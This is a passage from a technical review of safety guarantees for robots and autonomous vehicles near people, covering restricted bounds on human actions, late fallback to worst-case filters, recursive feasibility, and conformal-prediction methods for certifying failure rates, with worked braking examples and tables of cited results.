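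$$V_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}}(x(0),0) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; d(t) \in \tilde{\mathcal{D}} \text{ for all } t \in [0,T] \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \ell(x(t)) > 0 \text{ for all } t \in [0,T]$$

The guarantee still depends on the earlier conditions on the robot and its model, and it now also requires the human's action $d(t)$ to stay within the bound. If the action leaves the bound, safety is no longer guaranteed, but the guarantee applies again if the state is still in the safe set when the action returns to the bound.

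Hu and colleagues point out that this restriction is the robot's inference, not a limit on what the human can do. Tyres and engines limit a driver whether or not the robot knows about them, but a driver can still do something the robot considers unlikely. So the theorem doesn't guarantee unconditionally that the robot won't hit people.

If everything else holds, the guarantee implies that a failure is no more likely than the human leaving the bound at some point, but it doesn't give a probability of safety. To calculate how likely the human is to leave the bound, an engineer has to know that the model's probabilities match how often people act in each way, that the people the robot meets resemble those in the data, and that they don't change their behaviour because of the robot. The first condition did not hold for Driggs-Campbell and colleagues' nominal 90% sets, which contained about 70%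 of new trajectories.

The exclusion threshold applies to each goal separately, so the total probability excluded can exceed it. In the highway run described earlier, the eight excluded goals together made up 8% of the robot's belief. Eight goals just under the 5% threshold would have made up nearly 40%. The actions ruled out may have a lower total probability than the excluded goals, because a goal the robot keeps can allow some of the same actions. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by testing the inference on a large dataset, or taking it from whoever supplies the inference module as part of a "contract" about the module's reliability.

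### Falling back too late

Tian and colleagues say their filter automatically reverts to the full worst case when the model fits badly. But by the time the bound on human actions widens, the robot may already be in a state that the wider bound would have kept it out of.

Take the braking example again. The human is 15 m away beyond the collision radius, the gap is closing at 10 m/s, and the robot can brake at 8 m/s². If the robot believes that the human can accelerate at no more than 4 m/s², the earlier formula requires 12.5 m, so the state counts as safe with 2.5 m to spare. Now the human accelerates at 7.5 m/s², and the robot brakes fully at the same instant. The closing speed falls by only 0.5 m/s each second, and they collide when

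$$10t - \tfrac{1}{2}(8 - 7.5)\,t^2 = 15, \qquad t = 20 - \sqrt{340} \approx 1.56 \text{ s}$$

The robot needed 100 m to be safe against this human. It had only 15 m before anything unusual happened, so even perfect detection couldn't have helped.

A real robot also takes time to react. If it holds its speed for $\delta$ seconds before braking, the gap shrinks by $10\delta + 3.75\delta^2$ and the closing speed rises to $10 + 7.5\delta$.

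| Delay before full braking | Time to collision | Closing speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.56 s | 9.2 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 1.31 s | 11.3 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.17 s | 13.4 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.07 s | 17.5 m/s |

The robot can tolerate smaller errors, but only within a narrow margin. If it starts braking immediately, it can cope with a human who accelerates at up to 4.67 m/s². At 4.5 m/s², it has to start braking within about 0.03 seconds, which is less than one step of a controller that runs ten times a second.

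The fallback does work if the robot detects unusual behavior early enough. Suppose the robot notices something odd and brakes fully before the human accelerates at 7.5 m/s². If the human holds their speed until then, 0.9 seconds of warning is enough to avoid a collision. If they are already accelerating at 4 m/s², the robot needs 2.1 seconds. Nakamura and Bansal's confidence estimate gained about two seconds in each of their scenes because the start of a U-turn is detectable early, but a driver who behaves exactly as forecast until the last moment gives no such warning.

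Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, staged a similar failure with two small wheeled robots and a wall. A filter that accounted only for what was visible let its robot drive up to a blind crossing, then reacted too late when the other robot came out. Their own filter assumed that something might be moving behind the wall and steered the robot away before anything was visible.

### How small exclusions add up

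Suppose the robot excludes actions with a total probability of 0.1% at each decision, that this figure is accurate, and that the robot decides ten times a second. In ten minutes it makes 6,000 decisions. If they are independent, the chance of at least one excluded action is

$$1 - 0.999^{6000} \approx 0.998$$

The expected number is six.

The decisions aren't independent, though. Someone who is accelerating unusually hard, or paying attention, will probably still be doing so a tenth of a second later. If excluded actions come in runs of three seconds, or 30 decisions, ten minutes contains about 200 chances for a run, and the probability of at least one falls to 18%. If a person either takes excluded actions throughout or never does, the probability is 0.1%. So an engineer who knows only the rate per decision can't tell whether an excluded action in ten minutes is almost certain or very unlikely.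 Guaranteeing a probability below 1% however the excluded actions are grouped would require a rate below about one in 600,000 per decision.

An excluded action doesn't always cause a collision. In the braking example, the human can accelerate at 7.5 m/s² for up to 0.29 seconds without causing a collision if the robot brakes fully throughout and the human then returns to 4 m/s² or less. Even against Hu's misleading human, 29% of the runs in which the human broke the bound ended safely, and most people who break it aren't trying to hit anything.

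Grouping therefore makes breaches rarer but longer, and a single three-second breach is far more dangerous than thirty separate breaches of a tenth of a second.

### Other ways the bound can fail

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) addresses the same problem for errors in a robot's model of its own motion. If the estimated set of disturbances doesn't cover the real one, the robot may be unable to stay in its supposedly safe set, which "can end all safety guarantees". The paper's method therefore keeps testing the model against new observations between updates, much as the confidence methods do with models of people.

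Such a test can only compare the hypotheses the robot has. Bayes' rule divides the probability among them even if all are wrong, and the least wrong one may end up with nearly all of it. For example, Bansal and colleagues' ordinary Bayesian robot hit a walker who headed for a point midway between two known goals. A low-confidence hypothesis can account for such behaviour. Without one, Tian and colleagues' filter failed to prevent collisions with distracted drivers.

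Widening the forecast when confidence is low doesn't help if the robot then prunes it. In satellite tracking, a version of this problem is called *probability dilution*. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) explains that as uncertainty about two satellites' paths grows, the calculated probability of a collision rises to a maximum and then falls, so worse data seem to make the satellites safer. The fall would be correct if the satellites moved at random, because a wide scatter makes a hit less likely, but it is misleading when the spread represents ignorance about paths that are already settled. A person crossing a room usually knows where they are going, so the low-confidence forecasts in Fisac and colleagues' method, which spread probability thinly, can mislead in the same way.

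Trust can also return too soon. In Nakamura and Bansal's U-turn, confidence recovered during the manoeuvre, once the network's forecasts had improved. They found that lowering the minimum allowed confidence, $\beta_{\text{low}}$, made trust return sooner but did not change how quickly it fell. A stretched forecast has a low probability density near its centre, so an action close to the prediction is strong evidence for the network's original forecast. With two controls, an action exactly as forecast multiplies the odds in favour of the network by $1/\beta_{\text{low}}$, which is 33 for a value of 0.03 and 3.3 for 0.3. An engineer who lowers $\beta_{\text{low}}$ to get a wider bound after a surprise therefore also shortens the period of caution.

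Finally, people respond to the robot. *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pedestrian who changes course because a vehicle isn't yielding. A bound fitted before the robot arrived is based on people who had never met it. If people learn that it always stops, some may step out in front of it at distances that nobody in the data would have risked. Hu's simulated human went further and learned to keep the robot unsure of what it was facing. The full worst case covers both behaviors because it lets the human do anything within their physical limits.

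### The full worst case has assumptions too

Defenders of restricted bounds can reply that every worst-case analysis excludes some human actions. Leung and colleagues had to give the human's car the same limits as the robot's. Nakamura and Bansal cap the human's acceleration at 10 m/s² and turning rate at 2 radians per second, however low the confidence gets, to keep the forecasts from growing unrealistically large.

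Batkovic and colleagues require the model to rule out pedestrians walking into a parked car, "even though it would be physically possible to do so". Their proof needs places where the car is permanently safe, such as a parking lot or an emergency lane. They justify the exclusion partly by responsibility, since a properly parked car isn't to blame if someone runs into it.

The other reply is that a filter protects nobody if people won't use it. In Hu and colleagues' larger trials, the policy that guarded against every type timed out in most runs. An owner may switch off a filter that makes a robot do this, or the company may never deploy the robot. This is plausible, but simulated encounters can't test how owners and companies would behave.

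Every guarantee is conditional, but some conditions are more reliable than others. An engineer can check a limit on acceleration against the grip of tyres on a dry road, and that limit holds even for drunk or distracted drivers. A limit based on what drivers usually do fails when a driver does something unusual. In Hu and colleagues' exactly solved trials, the 3.3% failure rate came from human actions that breached a belief-based bound.

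### When is it safe to change the bound?

Narrowing the bound on the human's actions never makes the robot's current state unsafe, as long as the human stays within the new bound. Widening the bound can, because it may add unsafe states, and the robot may already be in one of them.

Several proofs avoid the difficulty by relying on uncertainty that never grows. They concern *model predictive control*, in which a robot plans a few seconds ahead, takes the first step and plans again. They aim to show *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if the robot has an acceptable plan now, it will have one at the next step too. Batkovic and colleagues assume that new information never enlarges the set of places where a person might be at a given future moment. The rest of the old plan then remains acceptable, and if that plan ends somewhere the robot can stay safely, the robot can always carry it out.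 *OA-MPC* (2022) proves a matching result for robots that can't see every obstacle. The space it predicts to be safe at a given moment never shrinks as that moment approaches.

Forward reachable sets have this property when the bound is fixed. Suppose the robot allows for human accelerations of up to 4 m/s². It then forecasts that in two seconds the human will be at most 8 m ahead of where they would have been at constant speed. After one second, a human who has accelerated at the limit is 2 m ahead and 4 m/s faster, so the forecast for the same moment is still 8 m. If the robot now loses confidence and raises the bound to 7.5 m/s², the forecast rises to 9.75 m, and a plan that only just cleared 8 m is no longer acceptable. Every method that widens the bound when confidence falls loses this property, and it does so in the encounters where safety matters most.

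*Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) builds a pedestrian model to satisfy the condition, assuming that pedestrians will keep to pavements and crossings. But the model's forecasts can be consistent from one moment to the next and still be wrong about someone who crosses elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues give a condition that does allow jumps. Between updates, the forecast for a given moment may not grow. At an update it may change in any way, as long as the robot's current state lies in the new safe set:

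$$x(t_k) \in \mathcal{S}(t_k^+)$$

Here $t_k$ is the time of the update and $\mathcal{S}(t_k^+)$ is the set of states from which a backup manoeuvre works under the new forecast. The robot's current state must be in this set, but the rest of the old safe set need not be. If the robot's state is in the new set at every update, the robot avoids colliding with the human under every motion that the forecasts cover.

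The condition is easy to check, but the theorem assumes it holds and doesn't provide a way to ensure it. In the braking example, the condition fails by 85 m. For a robot that steers by accelerating, the filter also failed in 30 of 100 simulations with the most obstacles, because either the robot collided or the filter found no permitted control. These failures don't contradict the theorem, since the implementation checks safety only at sampled times and uses a simplified condition at the end of the backup manoeuvre.

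*HumanHalo* (2025), a method for flying a small drone among people, acknowledges the same difficulty. Its "conditional recursive safety" assumes a cautious enough forecast and recursive feasibility. The paper notes that keeping the drone in a verified safe set could enforce recursive feasibility, but computing that set is a Hamilton-Jacobi problem, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Instead of enforcing recursive feasibility, the paper reports that the planner always found a solution in the ordinary test runs.

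Other work makes the new safe set available sooner. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, start the solver from the old solution instead of from scratch. They prove that any error makes the result too cautious, and in their examples the standard method took 1.6 times as much computing time. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* replaces the calculation with a lookup. Both methods shorten the delay in the table above but leave its first row unchanged.

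*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes a stopgap in which the robot retreats to a smaller part of the old safe set where the old assumptions still hold, and waits there for the new solution. This suits a disturbance that varies by location, such as wind, but a person who has broken the bound can break it wherever the robot goes.

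### Staying safe until the model has been tested

The remaining option is to start from the full worst case and narrow the bound only after watching the person, much as Bansal and colleagues suggest waiting out the longest learning time. States that were safe under the original bound then remain safe under the narrower one.

The distance needed for the test depends heavily on closing speed. If the human can accelerate at 7.5 m/s² and the closing speed is 10 m/s, the robot must still be 100 m away when the test ends, so a three-second test must start at 130 m. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the robot needs only 4 m at the end and 10 m at the start. A robot that approaches slowly can test people at close range and speed up afterwards.

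Testing protects against lasting differences between people, such as those between a pedestrian and a Segway rider, but not against someone who changes their mind after the test. If that can happen at any moment without warning, the robot must always be in the full worst-case safe set, and the restricted bound adds no safe states. So any extra room the robot gains depends on assuming that people don't change suddenly, or that they give some sign first.

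Hu's method tests the robot's inference at the start of each encounter. If the inference looks unreliable from the current position and belief, the system does not use the belief-based filter. Instead, it hands control back to a human driver or switches to a more cautious filter, if one is certified safe in the current state. The robot can repeat the test during the encounter, but a late switch is still subject to Kim and colleagues' condition. Handing over to a driver who hasn't been watching the road also takes time, and the braking example allows only 1.56 seconds.

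## Can statistical testing put a number on the remaining risk?

A restricted bound gives a guarantee that holds while the human stays inside it, but it doesn't show how often they will leave it. An engineer can try to estimate this by running many encounters and counting the failures. Much recent work does this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book. The method makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, so it works even with a neural network that nobody can analyse.

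### From past errors to the next one

Suppose a robot forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. An engineer has measured the forecast's error on 19 recorded walks not used to train it, called the *calibration samples*. A 20th person then walks past. If nothing sets this person apart from the others, each of the 20 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new error has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19. A circle centered on the forecast position, with the largest of the 19 earlier errors as its radius, therefore has a 95% chance of containing the person. This is true however poor the forecast is, but a poor forecast needs a large circle.

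With $n$ calibration errors and an allowed failure probability $\alpha$, the radius is the $p$-th smallest error, where

$$p = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, the radius is the 95th smallest error. If $p$ is larger than $n$, there are too few samples for a finite radius.

The argument requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent samples from one source are exchangeable. The condition fails if the 19 walkers were commuters and the 20th is a child, or if the 20th changes course because of the robot.

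The probability that a new sample falls inside the circle is the *coverage*. The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 walks the engineer might have recorded. If the recorded walks happen to have small errors, the circle is too small, and the coverage is below 90% with probability $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%. A careful statement therefore needs a second number, the *confidence*, which is the probability that the recorded samples produce a circle with at least the stated coverage.

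### Counting failures

The same reasoning applies to whole encounters. Run $N$ independent encounters and let $k$ of them end in failure. Choose a failure rate $\varepsilon$ and a small probability $\beta$ of being wrong. If

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \;\le\; \beta$$

then the true failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence at least $1-\beta$. The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer if the true rate were exactly $\varepsilon$.

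If two of 100 runs fail, the engineer can be only 88% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. At a rate of exactly 5%, the probabilities of zero, one and two failures are 0.006, 0.031 and 0.081, so the chance of seeing two or fewer is 0.118. For 95% confidence, the engineer can state only that the rate is below 6.2%. If none of the 100 runs fail, the corresponding probability is 0.006, and the confidence that the rate is below 5% rises to 99.4%.

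If no run fails, the condition reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$, which requires about $\ln(1/\beta)/\varepsilon$ runs. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 99.999% confidence therefore takes about 115,000 runs without a failure, which is easy in simulation but very hard with real people.

### Certifying a learned safe set

In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) use this bound to check value functions learned by DeepReach. They draw states at random from the learned safe set, simulate the learned avoidance policy from each, and count the runs that fail.

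An earlier version of the method accepted only safe sets in which no sampled run failed, so a few bad states could force it to discard a large region. In the main example, which has three cars and nine state variables, allowing some failures lowered the certified safety from 99.999% to 99.974% but increased the certified volume by 45%, from 0.56 to 0.81.

In one test of this system, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated runs failed. With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is therefore safe. Reducing the chance that this bound is wrong from 10% to $10^{-16}$ lowers the bound only to about 99.97%, because the test used millions of runs.

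Lin and Bansal also improved the network by retraining it on the simulated outcomes, giving optimistic errors 1,000 times the weight of cautious ones. At 99.99% safety, this added 2.3% to the certified volume for the three cars. For a rocket landing near no-go zones, the original network yielded no certifiable safe set, but the retrained one yielded a set with a volume of 0.19.

In these examples, the learned policy steers all three cars, so there is no opponent. Each starting state has only one outcome, and one simulation shows whether it is safe. With a hostile human, the outcome also depends on the human's strategy, and we can't be sure that a simulation included the worst one. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

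The certified rate is also an average over the sampled states. If failures cluster near the boundary, a planner that keeps pushing against the filter will fail more often than the certified rate, because it spends much of its time there.

### Testing where the inference is likely to work

Hu extended the method to the belief-space filter by sampling starting beliefs as well as positions and giving the simulated human a fixed policy trained to mislead the robot. Each run lasted ten seconds. The human left the inferred bound in 475 of the 20,000 runs, and most of the failures occurred in those runs.

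An engineer who wants a higher safety rate can keep only states with a larger value, but this also discards good states. Raising the required value from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified safety from 97.34% to only 98.7%. Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict whether the human would stay inside the inferred bound for the whole run. The *trusted inference region* is the part of the safe set where the classifier predicts that the human will stay inside the bound. Hu then repeated the test with starts drawn only from that region.

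| | Whole learned safe set | Trusted region only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures | 438 | 107 |
| Failures in which the inference was wrong | 338 | 101 |
| Failures in which the inference was right | 100 | 6 |
| Certified safety, at 99.999% confidence | 97.34% | 99.21% |

The improvement is larger than the design explains. The classifier is meant to screen out inference errors, yet failures with correct inference also fell, from 100 to 6. Hu doesn't discuss this. Perhaps the starts where inference is likely to fail are also physically difficult.

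The filter has to reject some starting states to reach its certified level of safety. In a separate test set, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states and misjudged 0.92%. Without the classifier, the filter would have to reject far more to reach the same level.

The 99.21% applies only to the encounters the filter accepts. Suppose it refuses 467 out of 10,000 encounters. At the certified rate, the accepted encounters produce up to 75 failures. To keep total failures below 100, whatever takes over in the refused encounters can fail in no more than about 5% of them, even though the classifier flagged them as hard. A driver who has to take over without warning may fail more often than that.

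### One opponent and one planner

The 0.79% failure rate, about one in 127 encounters, came from a simulated human who was trying to cause a failure. That rate would be terrible for a car among ordinary pedestrians, but Hu expects a less aggressive human to cause fewer failures. This is plausible, since in earlier trials with the same kind of filter, encounters with people who simply walked to a goal were much safer than encounters with misleading ones. The certificate doesn't establish a lower rate, though, because it holds only for the opponent used in the test.

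Hu's fixed opponent only approximates the worst case, and another round of training might produce an opponent that exploits the filter better. Other opponents can be worse, as the earlier trials showed when the misleading human could also break the inference hypothesis.

The test result also applies only to the planner that was tested. Hu's runs combine one planner, one filter and one human policy. A new planner that approaches people faster would lead to different encounters, so the 99.21% would no longer apply and someone would have to repeat the test. A worst-case filter, by contrast, protects the robot whatever its planner does. Part of the reason for having a separate filter is that an engineer can install a new planner without redoing the analysis, and a statistical test loses that benefit.

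### Calibrated circles around pedestrians

The other use of conformal prediction is to calibrate the forecast before the robot plans, as in the example with 19 walkers. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) forecast pedestrians' positions with a neural network and put a calibrated circle around each predicted position. The robot plans a path that stays out of the circles, takes one step, and plans again with new forecasts.

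For the whole path to be safe, every circle has to contain the person at its time step. Lindemann and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability equally among the time steps. For 95% safety over 20 steps, each circle needs 99.75% coverage. With 2,000 calibration walks, its radius is therefore the fifth-largest error at that step.

This division makes the circles larger than necessary, because someone who strays from the forecast at one step usually strays at the next too. In a simulation with three pedestrians, the circles contained 498 of 500 test walks, more than the 475 needed to meet the target. In a second simulation, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians. One of 100 runs broke the safety constraint, which by the binomial bound is just enough to support a violation rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

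The freezing robot problem returned when the planner had to cover the full 30 seconds of the junction test, because it couldn't find a path that avoided all the circles. It could proceed only by looking five seconds ahead and replanning. Lindemann and colleagues also softened the safety constraint so that the planner always had a solution, and used the smallest calibrated radius for each look-ahead time. Because of these two changes, the theorem applies less directly to the planner that was tested.

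### Calibrated actions and reachable sets

*Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Muthali, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calibrates the bound on human actions instead of positions. It starts from Trajectron++, the forecasting network that Nakamura and Bansal used, and estimates how large the network's errors in acceleration and turning rate will be. A reachability solver then turns the resulting intervals into forward reachable tubes.

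They adjust the intervals while driving. After each observation, a widening parameter $\theta$ changes by

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \xi\,(m - \alpha)$$

where $m$ is 1 if the driver's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and $\xi$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one miss widens the interval as much as 19 hits narrow it. The share of misses therefore settles at 5% even if driving behaviour changes over time, and the method doesn't need exchangeable data. However, the 5% is a long-run average. An hour of easy traffic can pay for a series of misses in one dangerous encounter.

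With several cars nearby, each car needs a lower miss rate than the overall target. To keep the overall miss rate at 5% with three cars, Muthali and colleagues allow each car a miss rate of $1 - 0.95^{1/3}$, or about 1.7%, assuming that the drivers act independently given what has happened so far.

In 100 nuScenes scenes, their tubes contained at least 96% of the cars' positions at every look-ahead time, against a target of 95%. Nakamura and Bansal's tubes, set to the same target, were larger but contained only 82% to 93%. On Waymo data, Nakamura and Bansal's method came close to or exceeded the target. So a confidence estimate can widen a forecast at the right moments and still leave its overall coverage wrong.

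Calibrated sets can still be large. Muthali and colleagues' sets averaged 39 m² half a second ahead, but 3,713 m², about half a football pitch, three seconds ahead. In planning tests on 200 Waymo scenes, the robot car got on average only 54% of the way to the recorded driver's position at three seconds. It had no collisions, which supports a collision rate below 1.5% at 95% confidence. The other cars replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't make room for the robot or respond badly to it.

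### Calibrating the safety margin

Coverage counts every miss equally, whether the forecast is off by a centimetre or three metres. *Conformal risk control* instead limits the average loss. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set the margin of a safety filter.

Let $h$ be the squared distance between robot and person minus the squared safety radius. The filter allows only robot actions for which

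$$\dot{h} + h \ge \lambda$$

apart from a small correction for time steps. This limits how fast the separation may shrink, like the rule for responsible drivers described earlier, and $\lambda$ is an extra margin for errors in the forecast. The loss is the amount by which the error in predicting the left side exceeds $\lambda$. Gonzales and colleagues choose the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps the average loss in simulated encounters below a limit $\alpha$. A small neural network then learns to estimate the right $\lambda$ from the current situation.

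They ran 100 head-on encounters with one person and 500 crossings of a simulated crowd.

| Filter | One person: collisions | One person: reached goal | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin that adapts to the situation | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

A fixed margin large enough for the worst moments nearly froze the robot. In the crowd, the robot also collided more often with this margin than with the adaptive one. The overcautious planner in Trautman's cafeteria experiment was likewise both slower and less safe.

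These are good results for a method of tuning a filter, but Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed its 99% safety target, which they attribute to errors in the network that estimates the margin. Their algorithm, as written, also leaves out an extra margin that the theorem requires. A limit on the average loss only weakly limits how often large losses occur, so for 99% safety the theorem adds at least $\alpha/0.01$ to $\lambda$. With their choice of $\alpha = 0.01$, the extra margin is at least 1. For a robot and a person who are both standing still, that alone would increase the required distance from 1 m to 1.41 m.

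The 99% in the theorem also applies to a single 0.1-second step that starts in a safe state. Each head-on run has 80 steps. If violations were independent, 55% of runs would contain at least one.

### When the robot changes what people do

The calibration methods for pedestrians use recordings or simulations of people, and the planner then does something that wasn't in the data. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't change how pedestrians move, which they argue is approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. Hu makes a similar assumption about the distribution of encounters. Hu's simulations included the opponent's reactions in every run, so the count was valid for that pairing, but real people may react differently.

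This assumption is doubtful for robots that are supposed to be less cautious. Evidence from crowds and merging traffic indicates that people respond to robots, and that a robot gets stuck if it ignores their responses. If calibration makes the robot bolder, its new behaviour may change how people respond and so invalidate the calibration.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the distance between tested and real encounters is 0.05, a system certified at a 0.79% failure rate could fail in as many as 5.79% of real encounters. Lindemann and colleagues suggest enlarging their circles to cover every distribution within some chosen distance of the data, but choosing that distance requires knowing how strongly people will react. Gonzales and colleagues' theorem contains a similar term, which they say is difficult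 to compute and probably small when behaviour changes gradually.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) alternates between making a plan for the robot and calibrating the forecast of how people will move given that plan. In simulated crowds, this gave a good balance between efficiency and consideration for the people. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues object that this method's guarantee holds only once the plan and the forecast stop changing, which may never happen.

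Their own method limits how much the plan can change at a time. The robot starts with a radius $r_0$ large enough to be safe and follows its plan in many repeated encounters. These give a calibrated radius $q$ for the current plan. A smaller radius would allow a bolder plan, which could make people move differently. Let $\kappa$ be the most that people's paths can shift, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius must cover both the measured error and the possible shift:

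$$r_1 = q + \kappa\,(r_0 - r_1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_1 = \frac{q + \kappa r_0}{1+\kappa}$$

In a simulation with a robot quadcopter among five others, $r_0$ was 8 m, $q$ was 1.31 m and $\kappa$ was 0.6. These values give a radius of 3.82 m. After five rounds, the radius was about 1 m.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation where a pedestrian moves away from a car, but the forecast ignores that reaction. The target coverage was 90%. When they recalibrated after each change of plan but ignored the effect of the next change, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the plan settled. When they calibrated only once, coverage fell almost to zero and stayed there. With the correction, coverage stayed at the target, and the radius settled at about 0.78 m.

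Low coverage didn't necessarily mean collisions, because this pedestrian strayed from the forecast by keeping clear of the car. But the same drop in coverage could happen with a pedestrian who steps forward when the car slows down. The quadcopter test is less informative, since every method was safe in all its runs and the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

The correction is only as reliable as $\kappa$. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for how far a person's path can shift when the robot's controls change, but it compounds the worst case at every step. For their pedestrian, with the car at least 0.8 m away, it allows a shift of about 190 m over five seconds for each 1 m/s change in the car's velocity, though the pedestrian can walk only about 7.5 m in that time. A usable $\kappa$ therefore has to be estimated from data, which they permit, but the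 guarantee then depends on that estimate. Their proof that the radius converges also requires $\kappa$ below one third. The quadcopter test used 0.6, though the radius settled anyway.

The theory assumes that people's movements change smoothly with the robot's. But if a car is slightly slower, a pedestrian can decide to cross instead of wait, which abruptly changes their path by metres. The robot must also fix its plan before each encounter, and it needs hundreds of encounters to calibrate each new plan. The car and pedestrian met 1,000 times per round. This method could suit a delivery robot that uses the same crossing every day, but not a car that meets a stranger on an unfamiliar road.

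Hu suggests that this method and *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), another conformal method for interacting agents, could extend the belief-space certificate. Such an extension would still need a measured limit on how strongly real people react to the robot.
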